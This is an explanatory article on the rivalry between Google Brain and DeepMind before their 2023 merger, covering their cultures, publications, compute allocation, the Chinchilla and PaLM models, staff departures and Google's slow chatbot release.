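# The rivalry between Google Brain and DeepMind before their 2023 merger

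## Two laboratories under one owner: origins, cultures and publications

Google Brain and DeepMind were artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories that had the same owner from January 2014 until April 2023. Google Brain was a team inside Google, in Mountain View, California, that worked on deep learning, which means training large neural networks on large amounts of data. DeepMind was a London company that Google bought. In 2015 Google placed itself under a new holding company, Alphabet, and DeepMind became a sister company of Google. For most of a decade the two laboratories did overlapping research under separate managers, and The Next Web wrote that by the end they had "developed an internal rivalry".

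In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Alphabet merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, presented the merger as the company's latest attempt to keep from falling behind. Jeff Dean had led Brain and Demis Hassabis had led DeepMind, and Hassabis took charge of the merged unit. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis gave up that post in August 2026 to become the unit's chairman, while Dean left to start a company.

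### A team in California and a company in London

Brain began in 2011 as a collaboration between Dean, his Google colleague Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng, a professor at Stanford University. It started in Google X, the company's unit for experimental projects. Dean had already worked on neural networks as an undergraduate. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* (2025), he described his 1990 thesis, which compared ways of splitting the training of a neural network across 32 processors. He had hoped that 32 processors would help a great deal, but he needed about a million times more computing power before the networks worked on real problems. Progress in chips began to supply that power only between 2008 and 2010.

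The team's first well-known result came in 2012, when it trained a network on 10 million images from YouTube videos and the network learned to pick out cats without being told which images contained them. A year later Google bought the small company of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and hired him and two of his collaborators. Noam Shazeer, a former Google engineer, joined the team after he came back to the building in 2012 to have lunch with his wife and happened to sit next to Dean's group. He later helped invent the Transformer, the neural-network design behind large language models (networks trained to predict text).

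Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in November 2010. They wanted to build a general-purpose AI, useful for almost any task, and started with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to obtain a reward. They first tested this approach on old Atari video games. The program received only the pixels on the screen, not the rules, and improved by playing. Such research needs expensive staff and computers and brings in no money for years, so the founders looked for a rich backer. Facebook and Elon Musk took an interest. On 26 January 2014, Google confirmed that it was buying the company.

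Reports of the price Google paid for DeepMind range from $400 million to about $650 million. *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023) gives the lowest figure, *Google Turns Down DeepMind's Autonomy Bid* (Analytics India Magazine) gives $600 million, and *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (*Washington Post*, 2023) gives $625 million. The Next Web reports £400 million, or roughly $660 million at the exchange rate of early 2014, so its figure belongs with the high estimates.

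The sellers also secured a degree of independence for DeepMind and an agreement that its headquarters would stay in London, according to a *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. The book is therefore a good guide to Hassabis's understanding of the terms, but a weaker one to Google's.

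The two laboratories sat in different parts of the company. Brain became part of Google Research, Google's wider research division, and Dean reported to Google's management. Hassabis ran DeepMind as a separate business and reported to Alphabet. In December 2019 Sundar Pichai, already chief executive of Google, also became chief executive of Alphabet, so both laboratories were now under him, though nobody below him ran both.

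### DeepMind's separate status and its bid for more

Alphabet classified DeepMind in its accounts as one of its "Other Bets", the category for businesses outside Google. Brain's spending on salaries and machines was therefore hidden within Google's very large budget, while anyone could read how much DeepMind lost in its separate accounts. The Verge, in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), described Google as paying for DeepMind's "large losses" and badly wanting some commercial return on its researchers.

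DeepMind's accounts show a profit from 2020 onwards. According to Smith, much of the income came from services DeepMind sold to other parts of Alphabet, alongside outside contracts such as one with Britain's National Health Service. Profit on sales to a parent company depends on the price the parent agrees to pay, so it is poor evidence that the research had begun to pay for itself. The earlier losses were also poor evidence that the research was worthless to Google.

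In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that DeepMind's leaders had tried and failed to negotiate greater independence from Google. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use, according to Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. Analytics India Magazine reports that the founders thought a non-profit structure was the right way to govern very powerful AI. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021, after about two years. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

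All of these accounts rely on Olson's one article, so they don't corroborate it. Still, the episode helps to explain the distance between the laboratories, because DeepMind's managers had spent two years asking for more separation from Google and had little reason to combine their research with that of a team inside it.

DeepMind remained independent in practice, though not in law. Smith writes that it operated "largely independently" until 2023, with its parent's money and hardware and the freedom to do research far from any product. It may have used that freedom in ways Google did not know about. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with the biographer, Hassabis secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind to compete with the investor Jim Simons. The claim comes from a headline on a second-hand summary, which is weak evidence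 by itself.

### "Do their thing" and "an army"

A former engineer told *Wired* in 2025 that Dean let people "do their thing", whereas DeepMind "felt like an army". The *Washington Post* had drawn a similar distinction in 2023, describing Brain as shaped by its researchers' interests and DeepMind as having a "singular, top-down focus".

At Brain, researchers largely chose their own problems and persuaded colleagues to work on them. They also allocated chips among themselves by pooling individual credits. Dean told Patel that he steered research by keeping an internal set of slides called "Go, Jeff, Wacky Ideas" and seeing who got excited. He thought this was a good way to start projects without giving orders.

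Shazeer gave Patel the best argument for such a system, which is that it encourages honesty. When leaders allocate resources from the top, every group has a motive to report that its project is going well and deserves more chips, whereas researchers with their own resources can admit that an idea is failing and drop it. Shazeer thought Brain had done this well. But he saw more collaboration, and fewer cases of five groups building the same thing, under the mostly top-down management of Gemini, the later joint language-model project. He wanted a mix of the two approaches in future.

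DeepMind's leaders made more decisions centrally. Hassabis had designed video games before he turned to AI, and TBPN Digest traces DeepMind's "strike teams" to that industry. Managers moved researchers onto a shared body of code and gave them a defined goal. This method suits problems that take years and have a clear finish, such as predicting protein structures, which DeepMind took up in 2016. Its system AlphaFold won the field's main competition in 2018, with the most accurate prediction for 25 of 43 proteins. In 2020 a new version reached an accuracy that the judges thought comparable to laboratory methods, and by July 2022 DeepMind was preparing to publish predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Hassabis had called the work "a lighthouse project" and the company's first major investment of people and resources in a scientific problem of that kind. A group of volunteers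 with pooled credits would probably have found it hard to stay on one problem for six years.

Brain was also physically closer to Google's product teams and more used to working with them. Its work went into speech recognition on Android phones, photo search, suggested replies in Gmail and recommendations on YouTube. In 2016 it helped to rebuild Google Translate around neural networks. Dean had done similar product work before Brain existed. He told Patel that in 2007 he learned that Google's translation researchers had won a government contest with a system that was too slow to launch. It took 12 hours to translate a sentence because it had to look up statistics on disk about 100,000 times for each word. Dean spent two or three months with the team and moved the statistics into the memory of 200 machines, which cut the time to about a tenth of a second.

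The engineer's contrast fits each laboratory's main work, but not all of it. DeepMind also did work for Google products. Analytics India Magazine lists WaveNet, a system that generates speech, and features for Android devices. Brain did a good deal of research with no apparent product use. In a 2016 experiment, its researchers had two neural networks invent a secret code while a third tried to break it. Others taught robots to pour liquid using videos of people pouring.

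Some former DeepMind employees remember it as more like a university than an army. One told Smith that DeepMind "bought academia" by hiring professors and graduates who would otherwise have stayed in universities, and that the early premise was to do research without thinking about making money. Sid Jayakumar, who spent seven years there, said the company had asked senior people to "replicate an academic setting within industry", and that AlphaGo and AlphaFold needed such a setting. The *Washington Post* also wrote that Dean ran his department at Google "like a university".

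The descriptions of the laboratories as two universities, and as a university and an army, are compatible if they refer to different aspects of how the laboratories worked. Both hired like universities and prized scientific papers, but they differed in who picked the large projects and how long managers could keep people on them. This was a difference of degree, and it may also have depended on where in DeepMind a person worked, since someone on a large engineering project would have seen more of the strike-team approach than someone in basic research.

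Hindsight may also have distorted these accounts. Smith's witnesses and the *Post* gave theirs in 2023, the engineer in 2025 and Mallaby in 2026, all after Alphabet had merged the laboratories and put Hassabis in charge. People who already know an outcome tend to exaggerate the qualities that seem to have led to it.

### What each laboratory published

The difference in management shows in the publications. Brain produced many conference papers on many subjects and gave away software, most importantly TensorFlow, a tool for building and training neural networks that Google released in 2015. DeepMind became known for a few very large projects and their papers in *Nature*, such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, and later AlphaFold. By 2020, however, only thirteen of DeepMind's more than one thousand papers had appeared in *Nature*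 or *Science*.

Few counts of papers or citations separate the two laboratories, and none of the good ones isolates Brain. The most careful comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) covers 66,175 AI and machine-learning papers from 2010 to mid-2023, each with at least one author at one of the leading companies. The papers come from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. To avoid favouring older papers, the study counts citations only in the year of publication and the three years after. It lists DeepMind separately because of its "significant operational independence", but its "Google" category combines all of Google's other AI laboratories, including Brain.

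| | DeepMind | Google without DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, 2010 to June 2023 | 755 | 10,094 |
| Mean citations per paper | 91 | 43 |
| Total citations these figures imply | about 69,000 | about 434,000 |
| How many times higher Semantic Scholar's citation counts run | 3.6 | 2.1 |

Google's other laboratories thus published thirteen times as many papers as DeepMind and collected about six times as many citations, so the average DeepMind paper was cited roughly twice as often as one of theirs. The last row of the table suggests that even this understates DeepMind's advantage per paper. Cottier and colleagues checked their citation counts against Semantic Scholar, another database, and found that OpenAlex fell short by more for DeepMind than for Google. If Semantic Scholar is right, the average DeepMind paper was cited well over three times as often. OpenAlex also missed papers. It labelled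 801 as DeepMind's, while a search for "deepmind" in authors' stated affiliations gave 1,182 results.

A few very highly cited papers, however, can raise the mean well above the figure for a typical paper, so the strategy of a few large projects raises the average. The main AlphaFold paper of 2021 had 8,965 citations on Google Scholar by March 2023, according to Zavrel's *Must read* (2023). Spread over 755 papers, those citations would add about twelve to the average. OpenAlex counts fewer citations, so the paper's actual effect on the Epoch average is smaller.

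Zavrel, writing for the search company Zeta Alpha, looked at the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year from 2020 to 2022. Google led in all three years. DeepMind was not among the twenty largest publishers by volume, but it ranked close to Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, in the top hundred. The most-cited paper of 2022 was about the database of AlphaFold's predictions, and the paper on PaLM, a very large language model from Google, came fifth. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said Google had 22 papers in the 2022 list, in a comment that Alibaba Cloud's developer site reprinted in Chinese. In a later analysis, Zeta Alpha counted six for DeepMind.

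Smith cites the same company for a different figure, that DeepMind produced 12% of the most-cited papers of 2022, which conflicts with the count of six in a hundred. The 12% may be a share of citations, which the AlphaFold database would increase, but Smith presents it as a share of papers, and the lower count is safer to use.

Citations measure attention among researchers. The origin of the techniques used in language models is a more telling measure of the contest over those models, and by that measure the order reverses. Cottier and colleagues identified 26 techniques behind large language models and checked which of them appeared in the ten largest models with public documentation. Fourteen of the techniques, including the Transformer, came from Google's laboratories other than DeepMind, and the ten models used these 55 times. OpenAI's techniques appeared 19 times and Meta's 13, with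 DeepMind behind Meta. The researchers call their choice of techniques somewhat arbitrary, so the exact numbers call for caution, but the gap is wide enough that some bad choices would not close it. Three of the ten models were DeepMind's, so DeepMind, too, was building on designs that its sister laboratory had published.

### The end of open publication

Six of the other models on that list came from companies outside Alphabet, including Meta, Baidu and Huawei. Google's openness about its research had helped its competitors, so in February 2023 Dean told staff at a quarterly meeting of the company's research division to hold back their papers until Google had turned the work into products. He said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. The *Washington Post* reported his remarks in May 2023, citing two anonymous people with knowledge of the meeting. Staff responded on the live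 stream with cheerful emoji, and one attendee said that OpenAI "was beating us at our own game".

Researchers working on language models had felt the change earlier. Google's executives declared a "code red" in December 2022, after ChatGPT's success. A former researcher told the *Post* that from then on, a paper could need repeated, intense reviews by senior staff before it was approved. Some researchers feared that others would publish their discoveries first, and some also worried that managers could use the new approvals to suppress awkward findings.

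That worry had a precedent in 2020, when Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Brain, asked for the withdrawal of a paper on the dangers of large language models whose authors included Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru refused and left the company in a dispute over whether she had resigned or been dismissed. The paper was published anyway, and by Zavrel's count it was the fourth most-cited AI paper of 2021. He does not list Google among its affiliations. So Brain's freedom to publish had limits even in its university years, though before 2023 those limits seem to have applied to particular papers, while Dean's rule covered a whole division. The reported rule did not extend to DeepMind, which was outside that division.

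Brian Kihoon Lee, a Brain researcher laid off in January 2023, wrote about the incentives to publish research in a blog post that April. He argued that in peacetime a leading company gains by publishing because the whole field grows, but that in wartime it also has to watch how fast its competitors' share is growing.

Shazeer gave a different answer in 2025, when Patel asked him whether Google should have kept the Transformer to itself. He said that AI was about as far from a fixed pie as anything could be, and that Google had probably needed to see other companies succeed before it understood the size of the opportunity. On this view, publishing brought Google information as well as rivals. The view was easier to hold once Google had recovered much of its lost ground, and Shazeer immediately added that Google now published "a little less".

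Dean told Patel that Google decides case by case what to publish. It might keep the most critical techniques secret, put others into products and describe them lightly afterwards, and publish the rest in full for the good of the field. As an example of the second approach, he cited night photography on Google's Pixel phones, where the team shipped the feature first and wrote a proper research paper later. In February 2023, two months before the merger, Brain's researchers had been told to publish their work only after it had gone into a product.

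## Competition for computing power and credit

Both laboratories used Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs. Researchers had always wanted more of them, but for years most models were small enough that a team could do worthwhile work with a modest share. Large language models changed this, because training a single one could occupy thousands of chips for weeks. The projects researchers could attempt now depended on how their laboratory divided its chips.

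### How Brain shared out its chips

Brain allocated chips through an internal market, the Brain Credit Marketplace. David Luan described it in 2024 on the Latent Space podcast, in the episode *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. He had run engineering at OpenAI, then spent about a year leading Google's work on large language models and helping to lead Brain. Each researcher received credits to spend on chips, whose price followed supply and demand. Luan said that anyone who wanted to run "a giant job" had to convince "like 19 or 20" colleagues "not to do work".

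Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, two other former Google researchers, described the same system to Bloomberg in an article that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished. They compared the changing price to the stock market. Goldie said that researchers pooled their credits, and that some ran jobs on their teammates' credits while the teammates were asleep or on holiday. Luan thought the market held Brain back, but Goldie saw some good in it and remembered this sharing as "a powerful way that you could bond together".

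Suppose that 20 researchers share 2,000 chips and each receives 100 credits a week. Luan, Dai and Goldie did not give the exact pricing rule, so assume that the weekly price of a chip is the number of credits on offer divided by the number of chips.

- If everyone spends all their credits, a chip costs one credit and each researcher gets 100 chips.
- If ten researchers go on holiday and leave their credits unspent, the price falls to half a credit and each of the other ten gets 200 chips.
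- If those ten lend their credits to one colleague instead, the price stays at one credit. The colleague gets 1,100 chips and the remaining nine get 100 each.
- If one researcher needs all 2,000 chips, the other 19 must hand over every credit they have.

Holidays can free up enough chips for a large job for a week or two, but a large language model needs them for much longer. In the example, an eight-week job would leave 19 people without chips until it finished, and each person who dropped out would take away 5% of the machine. Their careers would also suffer. Brian Kihoon Lee, the former Brain researcher, wrote in *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023) that Google had for some time linked researchers' promotions to outside recognition of their work. Being one of many authors on a paper probably earned a researcher much less recognition than publishing their own.

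The market had advantages for smaller projects. Researchers could test odd ideas without a manager's permission, and they had the incentive to be honest that Noam Shazeer praised. But the market made it difficult to pursue projects that were useful only at a scale requiring more computing power than any individual could obtain.

No comparable description of DeepMind's system seems to be public. *Advisor Perspectives* calls the laboratory "more top-down", and Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo there, recalled having ample computing power for the project. According to *Book Review*, Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Facebook and chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute. These accounts fit a system in which managers gave chips to selected projects, but AlphaGo was DeepMind's showpiece, and its researchers would have had plenty of chips under almost any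 system.

### Why Google did not build GPT-3

In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Luan, who was at OpenAI while his colleagues built it, remembered waking up stressed every day because he expected Google to finish first. Google had the chips and the inventors of the Transformer, including Shazeer, who had already given a talk about wanting a model with a trillion parameters.

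After moving to Google, Luan learned that its researchers "just couldn't get critical mass". He thought a research leader should act like an investment portfolio manager, persuading people to gather around a few good ideas, moving resources to whatever was working and closing down the rest. He said Google should have given Shazeer half of its TPUs, and that it would then have "destroyed" OpenAI. *Google Brain Team*, the team's page on the Google Research website, described a different kind of portfolio, with projects at different levels of risk and members who set their own research agendas.

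Luan is a good source on the marketplace but a less direct one on Google's failure to build GPT-3, because he was working at OpenAI at the time and inferred the cause from what he later saw at Google. His explanation also credits OpenAI's success to a focus he had helped bring about. Jeff Dean, who had more reason to defend the old arrangement, said in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* that he would "somewhat agree" with Luan's explanation.

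DeepMind didn't build GPT-3 either, though it had firmer central direction than Brain and the same rich parent. This suggests that Brain's market was not the main obstacle. In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, a former DeepMind researcher took it as obvious that the laboratory had the skill and the resources, and blamed its research culture and its appetite for risk. Go and protein folding had clear measures of success, whereas nobody could say in advance what would count as "solving" GPT-3. In 2019 it was also far from clear that training a network to predict internet text would produce such wide abilities. DeepMind judged itself by papers in elite journals, so it was unlikely to commit a great deal to a project with no obvious path to publication in *Nature*.

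One of Luan's own stories supports this view. While he was helping the OpenAI researcher Alec Radford finish the paper on GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, they noticed that its description of the model was about a paragraph long, because the design was standard. They expected the field's veterans to hate the paper for lacking novelty. Both of Alphabet's laboratories hired heavily from academia, where people held this attitude. The marketplace probably explains why a believer like Shazeer could not get enough chips at Brain, but it doesn't explain why so few people with authority in either laboratory believed in the project.

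In a memo that helped start Gemini, Dean said Google was splitting up "our best people" as well as its chips. Brain and the rest of Google Research had separate efforts on language models, other groups in the same two organisations worked on models that handle images as well as text, and DeepMind had its own models of both kinds, Chinchilla and Flamingo. Merging Brain with DeepMind could remove the barrier between the two laboratories, but it could not by itself gather individual Brain researchers' credits into one large project. That required managers to take control of the chips, which Google could have done at Brain without a merger.

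Chips were still scarce under central control. Dai said that in 2024, after the merger, a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. But the leaders of such runs no longer had to persuade researchers one by one to stop work.

### Gopher, LaMDA, Chinchilla and PaLM

Between December 2021 and April 2022, the two laboratories published papers on four large language models. DeepMind's were Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's were LaMDA and PaLM. LaMDA had 137 billion parameters and was built for conversation, while PaLM was more general and almost four times as large.

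The laboratories' work overlapped in dialogue as well as model size. DeepMind's paper on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), has a chapter of experiments in making the model converse, through prompting and through fine-tuning (further training). Google published its paper on LaMDA the following month. The models had different main purposes, but both laboratories were using chips and researchers' time to make a language model hold a conversation.

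A common formula roughly estimates the computing power needed to train each general model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens (word pieces) in the training text, and then by six. Six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, with about two when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program works out how to correct the model.

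| | Gopher | Chinchilla | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | DeepMind | DeepMind | Google |
| Date of paper | December 2021 | March 2022 | April 2022 |
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion | 540 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 780 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 | 1.4 |
| Training operations, estimated | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ | 25 × 10²³ |

The formula is only approximate. Its estimates for Gopher and Chinchilla differ by about a sixth, although DeepMind's researchers described the two models as having the same computing budget, and *EfficientLLM* (2025), a survey of efficient methods, repeats this. PaLM's lead is far larger than that difference, since it needed about four times as many operations as Chinchilla and five times as many as Gopher.

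PaLM also limits how much Luan's explanation can account for. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3 was trained on between one and two tokens per parameter, so by the same formula its training took fewer than 4 × 10²³ operations. By early 2022 Google had therefore completed a training run more than six times as large as the one it had failed to attempt two years earlier. Either researchers could assemble the computing power for a run that large under the credit system, or managers had found a way around it.

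Chinchilla came from an experiment on how best to use a fixed amount of computing power. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found that when developers double a model's size, they should also double its training text. Developers had been making models larger while keeping the amount of text about the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* traces that habit to rules published in 2020, which favoured models that were too large because they were based on extrapolation from the early stages of training.

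The DeepMind team then tested its finding by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, over seven percentage points higher than Gopher. It also beat GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG. Its smaller size made it cheaper to run than these models.

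The result is usually summarized as a rule that a model should have about 20 training tokens for each parameter. Under this rule, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N operations, or 120N². Setting this equal to the 25 × 10²³ operations used to train PaLM gives roughly 145 billion parameters and 2.9 trillion tokens. PaLM had nearly four times as many parameters and about a quarter as much training text.

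The rule is meant to minimize training error for a given budget, and a developer may have other aims. But developers usually depart from it to get a smaller model that is cheap to run, whereas PaLM was larger than it would have been under the rule. A better-proportioned PaLM would have needed much more text but cost less to use in Google's products.

The PaLM and Chinchilla papers came out only days apart, and training a model of PaLM's size takes weeks, so Google must have settled on PaLM's proportions well before DeepMind published its finding. PaLM's developers compared their model with Chinchilla in their paper, so they had at least seen its results by then. The two teams were working in parallel on closely related problems under one owner, but the papers do not show when either team told the other what it knew, or that either held anything back.

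Pooling chips would probably have helped less than one might expect. The final training runs of Gopher and Chinchilla together took about 11 × 10²³ operations. Adding that computing power to PaLM's training run would have made it about 43% larger, but then neither Gopher nor Chinchilla would have been trained. Sharing results earlier might have helped more, since Chinchilla had improved on Gopher with roughly the same amount of computing power.

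### Credit, code and "special status"

The laboratories also competed for recognition inside Alphabet. The evidence for this is weaker than that for competition over chips, because nearly everyone who complained did so anonymously and much of what they said is available only in other outlets' summaries.

According to MobileSyrup's summary of a 2018 report by the technology news site The Information, some developers in Google's other AI groups, including Brain, were unhappy that DeepMind brought in so little revenue. Others objected to a "special status" that let DeepMind work on projects that might produce nothing for years. DeepMind had also tried to build a video recommendation system for YouTube but had not finished it. The reported reasons included the time difference between London and California and a feud with YouTube over sharing data.

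The complaint about revenue was a little unfair, since Brain did not sell anything either. But YouTube used Brain's work in its recommendations, so Brain's researchers could point to a success in an area where DeepMind had reportedly failed.

The anonymous accounts differ on how much credit DeepMind wanted. According to MobileSyrup's summary, DeepMind objected to a "powered by DeepMind" label on some of the Google products it had helped to create. A passage from *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, suggests the opposite. The passage, which jp reposted on a chess forum in *Google "DeepMind" AI Chief Placed On Leave*, concerns DeepMind's 2016 announcement that it had cut Google's energy bill by 40%. Some insiders thought this was overblown, because Google had used algorithms to manage its data centres long before it bought DeepMind. One Google employee said the laboratory wanted publicity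 so that it could "claim some value added within Alphabet". The magazine overstated DeepMind's claim, since the 40% figure covered only the energy used for cooling.

The two stories can both be true. DeepMind's managers may have wanted credit for technical achievements without wanting the laboratory's name on products that other people controlled. Alternatively, the sources may have been describing different managers or repeating office gossip.

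The same grievance persisted when Alphabet merged the laboratories. In May 2023, The Verge's *Inside Google's AI culture clash* described them as "independent fiefdoms" and reported that some Google employees privately thought DeepMind cared more about marketing and hype than about breakthroughs like Brain's Transformer. The criticism had some merit for language models, since most of the techniques had come from Brain, but it is hard to defend as a judgement on DeepMind's research in general, because AlphaFold was clearly a breakthrough.

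Jon Victor and Amir Efrati used the word "grudges" in the headline of their 2023 article in The Information about the laboratories' decision to work together against OpenAI. Analytics India Magazine, summarising the report, attributed "small feuds" to the two sides' different philosophies. Almost all the specific complaints, however, come from Google employees and concern DeepMind. The DeepMind researchers in The Verge's article complained about their own managers, who put papers through layers of approval before anyone could submit them. Little is known about what DeepMind's staff said about Brain in private, and they may have had complaints that the press did not report.

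Even less is recorded about whether the laboratories had access to each other's code. TBPN Digest says that Hassabis moved researchers onto shared codebases when he applied DeepMind's methods to the merged laboratory. This suggests that the laboratories had mostly worked in separate code, which would have made it slower for one to build on the other's experiments. It does not establish that either refused the other access.

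### The case for two teams

Nobody in 2015 knew which approach to AI would succeed, and two separate laboratories could try different ones. DeepMind had started with reinforcement learning, while Brain's researchers produced the Transformer. Luan criticized Google's lack of focus, but he also gave a reason to value both approaches. He said that language models learn by imitating what people have written but have no goal to pursue, and he expected further progress to come from combining them with the lessons of reinforcement learning. A single laboratory that had concentrated on whichever approach looked better in 2016, when AlphaGo won, might well have neglected the Transformer.

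Lee defended Brain's freedom on similar grounds. He listed projects that had begun as pure research and later had a large effect on profits: TensorFlow, TPUs, the improvements to Google Translate, the Transformer, and JAX, another programming tool for neural networks. He thought that managers with business degrees would have put an end to the research that produced them. His list is a strong argument for letting researchers choose their own problems, but they can do that in one laboratory as well as in two. Lee also conceded that Google had been poor at turning the results into products.

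Having two teams is useful if they do different things, but on language models Google Brain and DeepMind often did the same thing. Gopher and PaLM were both Transformers, and by Chinchilla's standard both were trained on far too little text for their size, as GPT-3 had been. A second team gives little protection against a mistake that both teams make. Chinchilla is a better example of the benefit of independent work. While Google's researchers were training a larger model than anyone at DeepMind had, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained hundreds of small ones and found that the common practice of training large models on too little text wasted computing power. Google could use that finding in its later models, though it came too late for PaLM.

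Some researchers say this variety became harder to sustain once Google concentrated on Gemini. Antonoglou and his DeepMind colleague Misha Laskin left in 2024 to found a company because they saw reinforcement learning as the next frontier and were not sure Google would pursue it. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said researchers at the top laboratories work on language models partly because they "won't have any accelerators" (AI chips) if they don't. Founders of new companies have an interest in describing their old employers this way. But Google offered Goldie more computing power to persuade her to stay, and she told Bloomberg that her own company, after raising $335 million, had obtained about as much as Google had offered.

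## Why Google Brain's researchers left

The most famous departures were those of the eight researchers who wrote *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the Transformer to improve machine translation. Most of the best translation networks of the time read a sentence one word after another, so each step had to wait for the previous one. The Transformer compares every word with every other word at once, so the work can be split across many processors. This later made it practical to train much larger models.

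The bigger of the team's two models beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than two points on BLEU, a score that compares a machine's translation with human ones. It trained for three and a half days on eight chips. Training PaLM five years later took more than 100,000 times as many operations. A few colleagues could therefore do the 2017 work without asking everyone else to give up computing power, and they came together informally. According to *Transformers*, a July 2023 Financial Times article, three groups were already working on related ideas when Noam Shazeer overheard two of the researchers in a hallway and decided to join them.

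"Attention Is All You Need" lists three authors at Brain and three elsewhere in Google Research. Of the other two, Aidan Gomez was a University of Toronto student who did the work as an intern at Brain, and Illia Polosukhin, who gave no employer, had done his part at Google Research. None of the eight worked at DeepMind.

| Author | Affiliation on the paper | Left Google | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|
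| Illia Polosukhin | None (worked at Google Research) | 2017 | NEAR, now a blockchain company |
| Aidan Gomez | University of Toronto (intern at Brain) | 2019 | Cohere, which sells language models to businesses |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Google Brain | 2021 | OpenAI |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Google Research | 2021 | Inceptive, a biotechnology company |
| Noam Shazeer | Google Brain | 2021 | Character.AI, then Google again in 2024 and OpenAI in 2026 |
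| Ashish Vaswani | Google Brain | 2021 | Adept, then Essential AI |
| Niki Parmar | Google Research | 2021 | Adept, then Essential AI |
| Llion Jones | Google Research | 2023 | Sakana AI |

Five of the eight authors left in 2021, before ChatGPT showed how many people wanted to use a chatbot. Jones's departure became public in the summer of 2023, after the merger, and NVIDIA listed him as a co-founder of Sakana AI when it brought seven of the authors together in March 2024. The dates up to 2023 come from the Financial Times.

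Several of them told the Financial Times that Google was too slow to turn their work into products. Gomez complained that the products he used "weren't modernising". Parmar said the company "wanted to optimise for the existing products", and Vaswani thought it would be easier elsewhere to build computers that people could talk to. Uszkoreit instead wanted to use the Transformer to design medicines. By 2023 all four were running start-ups, and describing Google as slow could help them raise money. In Shazeer's case, though, there is good evidence that Google did block a product.

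### The chatbot Google would not release

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started building a chatbot as a side project around 2018. Google first disclosed the chatbot, then called Meena, in a 2020 research paper. The team wanted to release it in at least a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, said Google's leaders refused on the grounds that it did not meet the company's safety and fairness principles. Shazeer joined the project, the team gave the model more data and computing power, and Meena became LaMDA. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* report from March 2023, gives the fullest account of these events.

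Shazeer and De Freitas also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team experimented with it, but executives would not approve a public demonstration. At Google's annual conference in May 2021, Sundar Pichai presented two recorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane, but the public still could not try the model. Pichai asked the two men to stay but did not promise a release, and they left late that year to found Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate famous people and invented characters. Shazeer later said they had decided "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

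Google came close to a release again in 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer it fired after he published conversations with LaMDA and said it was sentient. Lemoine said Google considered launching a version at that year's conference but dropped the idea when his claims caused controversy inside the company.

Much of the *Journal*'s account relies on anonymous sources, but Google did not deny the refusals. A spokesman said the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that a research prototype was a long way from a product people could safely use every day.

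Google's reasons for releasing AI slowly became an issue in the US government's antitrust case against it. Alba and Nylen (2023) reported that Google executives testified that the company had been slow and cautious because AI was powerful and dangerous. The Department of Justice argued that Google had been far ahead and had held the technology back to protect its search monopoly. As evidence, the department pointed to how quickly Google released AI tools after Microsoft entered the market.

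That speed shows that Google had the technology, but not why it had waited. A company afraid of embarrassment would also move faster after a competitor had taken the first risk. Google may well have had both motives, since current and former employees told the *Journal* that executives feared for both its reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue.

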